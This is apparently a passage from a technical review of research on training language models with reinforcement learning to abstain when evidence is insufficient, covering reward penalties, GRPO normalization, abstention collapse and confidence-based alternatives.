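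Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning first on examples in which "I don't know" replaced 30% of the answers at random. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, the model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. They count this as a success because it halved the untrained model's errors. But the model trained without this step was right on 66% of the questions it answered, compared with 57% for the model trained with it, so the random abstentions seem to have made the model worse at mathematics.

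A model's starting point can affect how often it abstains more than the abstention reward does. On MedMCQA with an abstention reward of 0, Granite abstained on 78% of questions without prior fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning on examples with random abstentions, and 7% after fine-tuning on examples with abstentions only on questions it had got wrong.

### When the model improves past the threshold

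A penalty that should make a model abstain may fail to do so because the model gets better at answering. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, grade-school math problems without documents. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same reward when the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained for 100 steps with penalties above and below this value.

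| Penalty $\lambda$ | Threshold | Problems abstained on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | 99% or more (two runs) |

With a penalty of 2.93, answering lost about 0.18 points on average at the start, so the model should have moved toward abstaining. But within 40 steps, more than 75% of its answers were correct, and answering gained points on average. With a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, short of the 90% needed for answering to gain points, and by step 80 the rollouts contained no answers.

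Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because the model improves only through the answers it still gives. The model keeps answering if those answers become accurate enough before they disappear. Accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a run where the model hardly abstained, so the improvement didn't come just from skipping hard problems.

The threshold rule applies to each question, but the training mostly responded to the model's average accuracy. At the largest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts. At a penalty of 2.93, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the rest, so it was selective, but much less than the rule requires.

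A trainer should therefore choose the penalty from the accuracy the model will reach, which means measuring accuracy again during training. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for correct answers and making it stricter once the model has improved. They tested this on logic problems, where a 3-billion-parameter model could either collect a sure reward for an unproved claim or attempt an answer that a program checks. Models trained in this order attempted the checked answer on at least 67% of the problems throughout the strict phase. When the reward was strict from the start, the rate fell to 4–15% and recovered only to 20–47%. Bottman and Oblomkov haven't tried the schedule on abstention.

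In document-based training, a model that learns to read better could likewise raise its accuracy past the threshold when the evidence is sufficient. When the evidence is missing, the model can improve only by remembering the answer or guessing, so the penalty should still discourage it from answering.

### When the size of the penalty has no effect

GRPO divides each reward's deviation from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$, and four of eight rollouts abstain while the other four are wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1 and −1. With $\lambda = 4$, the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 2, so the advantages are the same.

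He and colleagues show that the size of the penalty has no effect in groups with only two different rewards. It matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

He and colleagues wanted a single model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt, with the penalty for a wrong answer, $\lambda$, set to match. An earlier attempt with ordinary GRPO had produced models that ignored the target. He and colleagues instead subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. A target of 90% requires a penalty of 9, which could then dominate training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets. By the end, a correct answer at that target earned 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, which leaves the confidence threshold for answering unchanged.

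Raising the target accuracy from 10% to 90% increased Qwen3-4B-Base's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. That was still 9 points below the highest target. Most of the test questions were about mathematics, science or general knowledge and came without documents.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, do not reward abstention at all. They train a model only to answer correctly, and a separate confidence estimator then withholds its least certain answers. The user can change the cutoff without retraining, whereas retraining TruthRL with different abstention rewards hardly changed how often it answered. Wei and colleagues saw a larger effect, so this probably depends on the model and the data. When both systems answered the same share of factual questions, the one with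 the separate estimator had an error rate 1.5 points lower on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. TruthRL's advantage over an untrained model with a good estimator came mostly from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

### A different reward for each question

*To Answer or to Abstain* sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. Its method, AWA-RL, trains search agents, which work from documents they retrieve from Wikipedia. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Before this training, the researchers estimate the chance $p$ that a version of the model trained without abstention gets the question right. Abstaining on that question then earns $1 - p$.

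If that chance is 0.3, an abstention earns 0.7, and the model would have to more than double its success rate before answering earned more on average. To encourage more attempts, the method replaces $p$ with $p^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the same abstention earns only 0.21, so answering is the better choice from the start. If the chance is 0.05, an abstention earns 0.45 with the same $\gamma$ and is still the better choice.

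The method also compares the abstention rate in each training batch with the rate predicted from the estimates. Suppose the predicted rate is 40% and the actual rate is 70%. The actual rate is halfway from the predicted rate to 100%, so the reward for abstaining moves halfway toward −1, for example from 0.7 to −0.15. This should stop the model from collapsing into constant abstention, but for that batch an abstention earns less than a wrong answer, even when the search found nothing useful.

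The next table shows averages for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The model first learned to search from 5,000 examples written by a larger model.

| Abstention reward | Correct, all questions | Abstained | Correct, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Fixed, 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
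| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 1$ | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

With $\gamma = 0.2$, AWA-RL beat the fixed reward of 0.2 on both measures of accuracy. With $\gamma = 1$, it was only slightly better than we would expect from the results for fixed rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. The difference was much larger without the 5,000 examples. A fixed reward of 0.05 then made the model abstain on 99.9% of questions, while AWA-RL with $\gamma = 0.2$ abstained on 24.6% and answered 45.9% correctly. As with TruthRL, these results don't show how many answers the retrieved documents supported.

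*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) replaces a set reward for abstaining with one that depends on how often the model's answers agree. The model writes an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. An and Xu sample ten replies to each question and group the answers by meaning. A reply earns a point for "sure" if at least five replies share its answer, and for "unsure" if fewer do. If six of the ten replies name the Counter Terrorist Unit, those six should say "sure" and the other four "unsure". Correct answers earn a separate reward.

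The tests used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and supplied no documents. On three datasets not used in training, Llama 3 8B scored 61–71 out of 100, compared with 40–50 for R-Tuning, on a measure that combines keeping correct answers with abstaining on questions the original model got wrong. On the training dataset, R-Tuning scored higher, 79.0 to 74.3.

Agreement among the ten replies would probably be a poor guide when the documents come close to answering the question, because a misleading passage can lead all ten to the same wrong answer. The moxifloxacin page in *CLADE* might do this. The reward would then teach the model to be confident in that wrong answer.

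### Using labels and prices together

Even when training examples are labeled for sufficiency, the reward still determines how confident the model must be to answer, because the model never sees the label and has to estimate from the text whether the evidence is sufficient. Suppose it gives a 70% probability that the passages about *24* establish the unit. If they do, it will read them correctly 90% of the time, and if they don't, it will guess the unit correctly 30% of the time. Under a reward that only checks the answer, its chance of success is 0.63 + 0.09, or 0.72. If the reward also uses the label and counts lucky guesses as wrong, the chance is 0.63. With $\lambda = 2$, the model should answer only if its chance of success is above 0.67, so it should answer under the first reward and abstain under the second.

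Labels don't help if the model never tries abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* also reports runs in which 30% of the training questions were unanswerable and the reward was 1 or 0. The model fine-tuned on the 5,000 search examples still abstained on only 1.8% of the test questions. Without those examples, the model abstained on 52.2%, and its correct answers fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The fine-tuned model had almost never abstained before these runs, so it probably had the same problem as Granite on the mathematics questions.

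## Why training can end in constant abstention

In abstention collapse, a model such as Granite starts abstaining even from questions it could answer. This is easy to miss because the average reward rises while it happens. Nearly all the research on it uses questions without documents.

### What a collapse looks like in a training log

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4.5 and an abstention earns 0. On 80% of the training questions the model has a 25% chance of being right, and on the other 20% it has a 95% chance.

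| What the model does | Coverage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | −2.355 |
| Answers a random tenth | 10% | −0.236 |
| Answers a random hundredth | 1% | −0.024 |
| Abstains from everything | 0% | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | 20% | 0.145 |

Going from the first row to constant abstention gains 2.355 points and requires no judgment. Learning to answer only the easy questions would add just 0.145 more, so the reward curve looks almost the same whether the model learns to do this or always abstains.

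Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, the gap between the average reward and zero shrinks roughly like 1/t, where t is training time. Each doubling of training time about halves the gap, so the reward curve looks like ordinary progress leveling off. A trainer can spot the collapse into constant abstention by also plotting coverage, especially on questions the model answered correctly before training.

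### How a group of wrong answers teaches abstention

A pilot study for *KARL* traced constant abstention to the groups of rollouts that GRPO compares. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with TruthRL's rewards of 1, 0 and −1, abstentions rose quickly and correct answers fell.

To find out why, they sampled a group of eight replies to each question from the untrained Llama and another from Qwen2.5-7B. They set aside groups without abstentions and groups with only one kind of reply, where every advantage is zero. Most of the remaining groups contained only abstentions and wrong answers.

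In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

| Reward for correct / abstention / wrong | Advantage of an abstention | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 / −0.9 / −1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |

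Any abstention reward above the penalty for a wrong answer, even −0.9, would give the same advantages, because the group contains only two different rewards. Suppose instead that one of the six wrong answers had been correct, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The correct answer would have had an advantage of 2.12, but each abstention would still have had an advantage of 0.71. With these rewards, abstaining becomes less likely only when a group has more correct answers than wrong ones.

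Abstaining is reasonable if the model can't answer the question. But training it to abstain on that question also makes it abstain more on questions it could answer or could soon learn to answer, because the same parameters control all its replies. As correct answers become rarer, fewer groups of rollouts train the model to answer. Once it abstains in all eight rollouts for a question, their rewards are equal and it learns nothing more from that question.

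With 64 questions per training step, Llama soon abstained on every question. With 128 or 256, correct answers also dropped early, but the collapse was less severe. The version that the researchers later compared with their own method still answered 46% of the Natural Questions test set. The mix of groups therefore makes collapse more likely but not certain.

### The decision to answer as a gate

Che and colleagues explain why a model might not recover. They treat the decision to answer as a gate with setting $v$, which the model opens with probability $\sigma(v)$. The model nearly always answers when $v$ is high and nearly always abstains when $v$ is very negative.

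If the model would be right with probability $q$, answering earns $m = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$ points on average, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The average reward for the question is $\sigma(v)\,m$, where $\sigma(v)$ is the probability that the model answers, so the gradient with respect to $v$ is $\sigma'(v)\,m$. The factor $\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$ is largest when the model answers half the time and shrinks to zero as the probability of answering does, because a model that almost never answers gets almost no feedback about answering.

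The KL penalty is supposed to pull the model back toward its starting behavior. The central identity in the analysis gives the strength of that pull:

$$\frac{d}{dv}\,\text{KL} = \sigma'(v)\,(v - v_0)$$

KL is the divergence between the current and the starting probabilities of answering or abstaining, and $v_0$ is the gate's setting in the frozen starting model. The term $v - v_0$ grows as the gate moves away from where it began, but the same shrinking factor multiplies it. With the penalty's weight $\beta$ included, the total push on the gate is

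$$\sigma'(v)\left[m - \beta(v - v_0)\right]$$

The table follows a question the model would get right 90% of the time. The penalty $\lambda$ is 4.5, so $m$ is 0.45. The starting setting is 2, and $\beta$ is 0.04.

| Setting $v$ | Chance of answering | Factor $\sigma'(v)$ | Reward's push toward answering | KL penalty's pull toward answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.113 | 0.020 |
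| −2 | 12% | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.0066 | 0.0030 | 0.0019 |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Both forces favor answering this question, but by the last row neither is strong enough to move the gate at a useful speed.

The KL penalty for total abstention is also small, less than 0.1 points with these settings, compared with the 2.355 points gained in the earlier example. Che and colleagues note that reversing the direction of the KL divergence would keep the model answering some questions, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero. Rewarding varied replies with an entropy bonus wouldn't help, because the bonus's effect on training also vanishes as the model stops answering.

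### The three conditions

Nothing so far explains why the gate closes on a question that is worth answering. In the models that Che and colleagues analyze, this requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents the collapse:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- All questions share a gate that depends on an internal signal with a limited range, such as a confidence between 0 and 1.
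- Abstaining is an action the model can choose during training.

The second condition links the easy questions to the hard ones. If each question had its own gate, each gate would settle at $v_0 + m/\beta$. That is about 13 for the 90% question, which the model would nearly always answer, and about −69 for a question it gets right 30% of the time. With a shared gate, losses on the many hard questions also lower the gate for the easy ones. The model can eventually learn to separate the two, but the shrinking factor makes this very slow.

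Training can also cause a model to meet the first condition. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite-3.3-2B on mathematics problems, replacing its wrong answers with "I don't know", and then used reinforcement learning. With an abstention reward of −0.95, which gives almost no reason to abstain, the model was right on only 27% of the problems it answered, compared with 46% before training. At that accuracy, answering every problem would give an average reward of about −0.47. When they set the abstention reward to −0.25, abstaining was therefore the better choice on average, and the model abstained on 81% of the problems. With a reward of 0, it abstained on 96%.

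### How group normalization erases the penalty

A penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer is meant to make the model answer only if its chance of being right is above 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. Under GRPO, this threshold holds only while the model answers reasonably often.

Once answers are rare, a group of eight rollouts seldom contains more than one. A group with seven abstentions and one answer has only two reward values, so normalization cancels the size of the penalty, as He and colleagues found. The answer's advantage is 2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. In a group of $G$ rollouts, a lone answer has an advantage of plus or minus $\sqrt{G-1}$.

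The average push on a lone answer is therefore

$$q\sqrt{G-1} - (1-q)\sqrt{G-1} = (2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is above one half. In effect, the penalty is now 1. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, answering loses 0.65 points on average under the intended rule, yet rare answers to that question have an average advantage of 1.06 and become more common.

This applies to every question with a chance between 0.50 and 0.82. Once the model answers these questions often enough for several answers to appear in one group, the size of the penalty matters again and makes the model answer less often. A model with a separate gate for each question would settle at answering them very roughly one time in $G$, so the group size would determine how often it abstains.

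Changing the threshold doesn't prevent a collapse either. In the example from the training log, the model's average chance of being right is 39%, so the average update from lone answers still favors abstaining.

DAPO discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward and samples new ones, but this doesn't help. If the model answers only one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so the trainer has to sample about 125 groups to find one it can use. Che and colleagues show that the expected update per sampled rollout stays the same. He and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which preserves the intended threshold for answering, but training can still lower the probability of answering across all questions until the model always abstains.

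### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B in three training runs and on Qwen2.5-7B in one, using short factual questions without documents. They chose training questions that met the first condition. On 80% of the questions, the model was right 15–35% of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90% of the time. The first token of each reply had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for abstaining, so the researchers could read the gate's setting directly. They did not divide rewards by the standard deviation, so normalization can't explain the results.

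They then measured the gate on 500 easy questions kept out of training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer the questions.

Three control runs used the same questions and random choices but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in each. This is strong evidence that learning from the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the gradient from the reward was zero and the gradient from the KL penalty was nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

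The larger model was more cautious from the start. When the prompt allowed abstention, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It too collapsed into constant abstention by step 10, and it began answering again somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, the median probability of answering was back to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still abstained from many easy questions. Few trainers would continue a run for thousands of steps in the hope of such a recovery, and it's unclear from a single run how often one happens.

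### Where the theory doesn't settle the matter

The strongest theorem covers models that write whole replies, but only if separate parameters control the wording of answers and the wording of abstentions. An ordinary transformer uses the same parameters for both, so the theorem does not apply to it. The experiments show that such models can still collapse, at least when they must choose between answering and abstaining at the first token. Che and colleagues did not test freely written abstentions, and a model that reasons about its passages before deciding has no such fixed decision point. The analysis also omits clipping, and both test models come from the same family.

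Other teams have used similar rewards without a collapse. TruthRL's Llama still answered more than half of the test questions, with and without documents. *TIAR* reports no runaway abstention in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with the same rewards, although each run lasted only 20 steps. Che and colleagues note that both studies used a penalty of 1, where the erased and intended penalties are the same. They also suggest that the data in those studies may not have met the first condition.

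That second explanation is doubtful for TruthRL. Before training, its Llama model gave more wrong answers than correct ones on the test sets, both with and without documents. If the training questions were similar, answering every question lost points at the start. The model may have improved quickly enough to avoid constant abstention, as in the race that Bottman and Oblomkov describe, or it may separate easy from hard questions better than the theory's simple gate can. Meeting the three conditions is a warning sign but does not guarantee a collapse in practice.

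### KARL's reward and its two stages

*KARL* changes the reward according to the other rollouts in the group. If at least one of the eight rollouts is correct, correct answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of −0.38 instead of 0.71.

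This rule alone doesn't remove the original problem, because abstentions still have an advantage of 1.73 in a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions. The training therefore has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, so groups without a correct answer have no effect. The other half use the new rule, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use the new rule.

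The mixture in the first stage strongly affects how often the model abstains. On Natural Questions, Llama abstained 40.6% of the time after training with the full method and 50.0% when the new rule applied to everything from the start. When the first stage used only the simple reward, the model never abstained again, because by the second stage no rollout contained an abstention to reward. The same may have happened to some models trained with Ground-GRPO.

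Training with small groups of rollouts also rewards abstaining on many questions the model can sometimes answer. If the model has a 20% chance of being right, all the rollouts fail 41% of the time in a group of four, compared with 17% in a group of eight. The model trained with groups of four abstained on 56.8% of questions. Groups of 16 were no better than groups of eight.

The new rule shouldn't be used unchanged with supplied documents. If the Karen Hayes question comes without the Bauer passage and each rollout has a 10% chance of guessing "Counter Terrorist Unit", there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight rollouts will guess it. The rule will then penalize every correct abstention in the group. When both passages are present but the model fails to connect them, the rule rewards it for abstaining although the evidence is sufficient. Labeling each example by whether its evidence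 is sufficient avoids both errors. The idea of first strengthening answers while keeping some abstentions still applies.

*TIAR* also uses the other rollouts, but it adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of abstentions after normalization, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers that were correct. Changing the abstention reward instead would also have changed the advantages of the answers, and doing so lowered accuracy by 0.76 points in the researchers' test. But in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the adjustment raises the abstentions' advantage from 1.73 to 2.73. It therefore strengthens the push toward abstention that *KARL* tries to remove, and is better suited to refining the choice between answering and abstaining in a stable run than to preventing a collapse.

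### Reporting confidence with every answer

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. It receives

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is the weight on being correct. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability estimates, and it rewards reporting the true chance of being right. When the system is in use, software withholds answers whose reported confidence is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.82.

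Correct answers need their own reward, $\alpha$, because a model could otherwise score higher by giving wrong answers. With $\alpha = 0$, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, but it would score 1 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. With $\alpha = 2$, the value used in the experiments, the first approach scores 1.39 on average and the second still scores 1. Che and colleagues show that $\alpha$ has to be above 1.

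In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47% to 78–81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence estimates were still poor, since their mean squared error fell from 0.27 to only 0.22, and a constant confidence of 50% would give 0.25. The single run at 7 billion parameters did much better, with coverage of 98%, accuracy of 94% and an error of 0.05. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the method is untested for models that write their confidence in words.

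A promising adaptation for supplied documents, which the experiments didn't include, is to set $Y$ to 1 only when the answer is correct and the context is labeled sufficient. Correct guesses made from insufficient context would then teach the model to report low confidence. With this approach, the model itself always produces an answer, so abstention depends on software that a user running the model locally could leave out.

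### Labels and a balance of evidence

When the training data labels whether the evidence is sufficient, a rollout's reward no longer has to depend on the other rollouts. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* gives 1 point for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. If the evidence is sufficient and a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions, all eight earn 0, so training on that group no longer pushes the model to abstain.

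Constant abstention can still score higher than constant answering. Suppose half of the contexts are sufficient, the model can't yet tell which, and it answers correctly 40% of the time when they are. Answering everything scores 0.2 points on average, and abstaining from everything scores 0.5. Answering everything would score higher only if more than 71% of the contexts were sufficient. An even split of the data is therefore not enough to prevent constant abstention in a weak model. GRACE also balances its data, but it rewards the model for treating sufficient evidence as sufficient even when the answer is wrong. Under GRACE's reward, with an even split, always answering scores at least as high as always abstaining.

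Training can also cause too much abstention if all the sufficient examples are easy. In a simple model from the same paper, each context has a difficulty, and the language model answers only up to a cutoff. If no sufficient context in training is harder than the cutoff, the language model gets no reward for trying to answer harder ones. Adding enough hard but sufficient contexts, such as ones with added distractors, raises the best cutoff. Without these examples, Qwen3-8B abstained more often when it should have answered. Its exact-match accuracy also fell by an average of 2.6 points over seven datasets, even though the test didn't allow it to abstain.

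The labels also have to match the contexts. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge whether evidence supported a causal claim. The model wrongly rejected 1.1% of well-supported claims after training on correct pairs and 91.1% after training on shuffled pairs. An automatic judge produced these figures, and most of the training effect came from supervised fine-tuning. Shuffling every pair is much more extreme than the occasional wrong label in a real dataset, so the result suggests that wrong labels can make a model reject too many claims, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice.

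Labels can't correct a model that already abstains every time, because its eight rollouts all earn the same reward whether or not the evidence is sufficient. A trainer therefore needs to track coverage on sufficient contexts from the first steps, and to stop the run or return to an earlier version of the model while some rollouts still contain answers.

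## Why models notice missing evidence and answer anyway

Training that rewards only correct answers makes a model less likely to abstain. The model can write in its reasoning trace that no passage identifies the main character of *24*, and then name a unit anyway. Most research on this failure uses mathematics problems that lack a necessary fact, so the missing information is in the question itself and there are no passages to search.

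### What training for correct answers does to abstention

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on competition mathematics. Every training problem had an answer, so abstaining never earned a reward. On word problems that people had made unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after it. The other three models abstained at most 1% of the time after training, although the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

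To counter this, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable problems so that they no longer had a definite answer. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 are written on a blackboard, one is erased, and the rest average 35 7/17. The model must find the erased number, which is 7. The rewritten problem omits "starting with 1", so several answers are possible. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model also trained on rewritten problems abstained, pointing out that the problem gave neither the first number nor how many numbers there were.

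The next table shows the results of replacing 10% of the training set with rewritten problems and rewarding a correct abstention as much as a correct answer. GSM8K is a set of solvable grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct abstention, ordinary training | Correct abstention, 10% rewritten | GSM8K, ordinary training | GSM8K, 10% rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 90% | 88% |
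| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 80% | 80% |

The smallest model learned almost nothing from the 10% share. With 30%, its average over three unanswerable test sets rose from about 15% to 90%, and its accuracy on solvable problems stayed about the same. With 50%, that accuracy fell from about 49% to 43%. Like Granite on mathematics, the model probably abstained too rarely at first to learn from a small share. A share that works for a 7-billion-parameter model may therefore be too low for a smaller one.

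Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and found about 13% unsound, so some training examples probably rewarded abstaining on a solvable problem.

Training on mathematics also raised Qwen2.5-7B's abstention on unanswerable factual questions from 1% to 94%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they didn't test the models on answerable factual questions, and a general habit of saying "I don't know" outside mathematics would produce the same result.

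### Which stage does the damage

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, some of which, such as MuSiQue, QASPER and SQuAD 2.0, supply a text to answer from. It compared training stages using Tülu 3, a series of models built on Llama 3.1 whose developers released a version after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and then DPO raised abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, lowered it.

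By contrast, abstention on questions whose context lacks a key fact fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. These questions matter most for a model answering from documents, so a trainer who starts from an instruction-tuned model may be starting with one that has already become worse at abstaining when it should.

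Two reasoning models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from. Both had learned to reason by imitating other models' reasoning traces, so reinforcement learning isn't the only reasoning training that can reduce abstention.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of six models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. The reasoning versions did worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-tuned versions did better at abstaining. This result came from four of the six pairs. All the models had instructions to stop and abstain as soon as they found that information was missing.

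### Separating noticing from abstaining

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have missed the gap in the evidence, or it may have noticed the gap and answered anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured noticing and abstaining separately. A judge model read each response, including its trace, and decided whether the tested model had recognized that something was missing. A separate judgment assessed only whether the response abstained. The judges agreed with human labels about 96% of the time on both tasks.

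The researchers tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. Both are larger than the small models this report covers. The questions came from mathematics, history, science and medicine, each with necessary information removed. The table divides the responses into three groups. This grouping relies on a manual check of 200 abstentions, which found that the model had recognized the gap in every case.

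| Model and training | Didn't notice | Noticed but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, untrained | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| Prompted to check first | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Prompted to check first | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |
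| Judge-Then-Solve | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% |

Before training, both models answered about 60% of the questions on which they had noticed a gap. This is the detection-to-abstention gap. Even so, failing to notice was the more common error, and it accounts for almost everything that remained after training. (For Qwen3 after ordinary reinforcement learning, the paper also gives a detection rate of 77.8%, which would put 14.2% in the middle column instead of 5.8%.)

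The prompt, which told the models to check that they had all the necessary information before reasoning, closed most of the gap without any training. With it, Qwen3 noticed missing information as often as it did with the full method.

### Deciding before solving

Judge-Then-Solve, the method by Gu and colleagues, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model starts its reasoning by listing what the question provides and what it requires, then gives a verdict. In one example, Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The model writes that the total number of slices is missing, gives the verdict "UNANSWERABLE", and has to end its reasoning there.

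The models first learned this format from 1,091 examples and then trained with GRPO. The reward has four parts:

- **Format:** 1 point for following the required structure.
- **Consistency:** 1 point if the reply matches the verdict.
- **Task:** 1 point for a correct answer or a correct abstention, and −1 for abstaining on an answerable question. This part counts only if the reply has earned the other two points.
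- **Length:** up to 0.1 points either way, and only for failures. Shorter traces score higher when the model should have abstained, and longer ones when it answered wrongly.

Leaving length aside, a correct abstention earns 3 points, while answering the same question earns 2 after the verdict "ANSWERABLE" and 1 after "UNANSWERABLE". The reward therefore strongly discourages a mismatch between verdict and response, but a model that is going to answer anyway earns more by giving the verdict "ANSWERABLE", even if evidence is missing. The format also forbids further reasoning after a negative verdict, which partly explains why models that notice missing evidence almost always abstain. The overall abstention rate is a better measure of how much the models improved.

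The format helped DeepSeek much more than Qwen3. DeepSeek abstained on 88.5% of the questions with the full method and 61.1% with similar training but no early verdict. For Qwen3, the rates were 72.4% and 69.2%. The length term added 8.8 points for DeepSeek and 4.7 for Qwen3. Each version was trained only once.

On answerable questions, DeepSeek's reported accuracy fell from 91.8% to 86.8%, and Qwen3's from 97.5% to 93.4%. The real loss may be larger, because these figures may exclude abstentions. One intermediate version of Qwen3 answered 76.8% of the questions but has a reported accuracy of 89.0%, which is possible only if its abstentions were excluded. If all the reported accuracies exclude abstentions, DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 91.8% to about 80% of all answerable questions, and Qwen3's from 97.5% to about 88%.

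An early verdict suits a pizza problem, where the model can list the given quantities and find that one is missing. It suits the Karen Hayes question less well, because the model has to identify *24* before it can determine that it needs a passage about the show's lead. OCC-RAG's format, which puts the verdict after the source analysis and reasoning, is probably better for questions that link several facts.

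### Rewarding shorter reasoning

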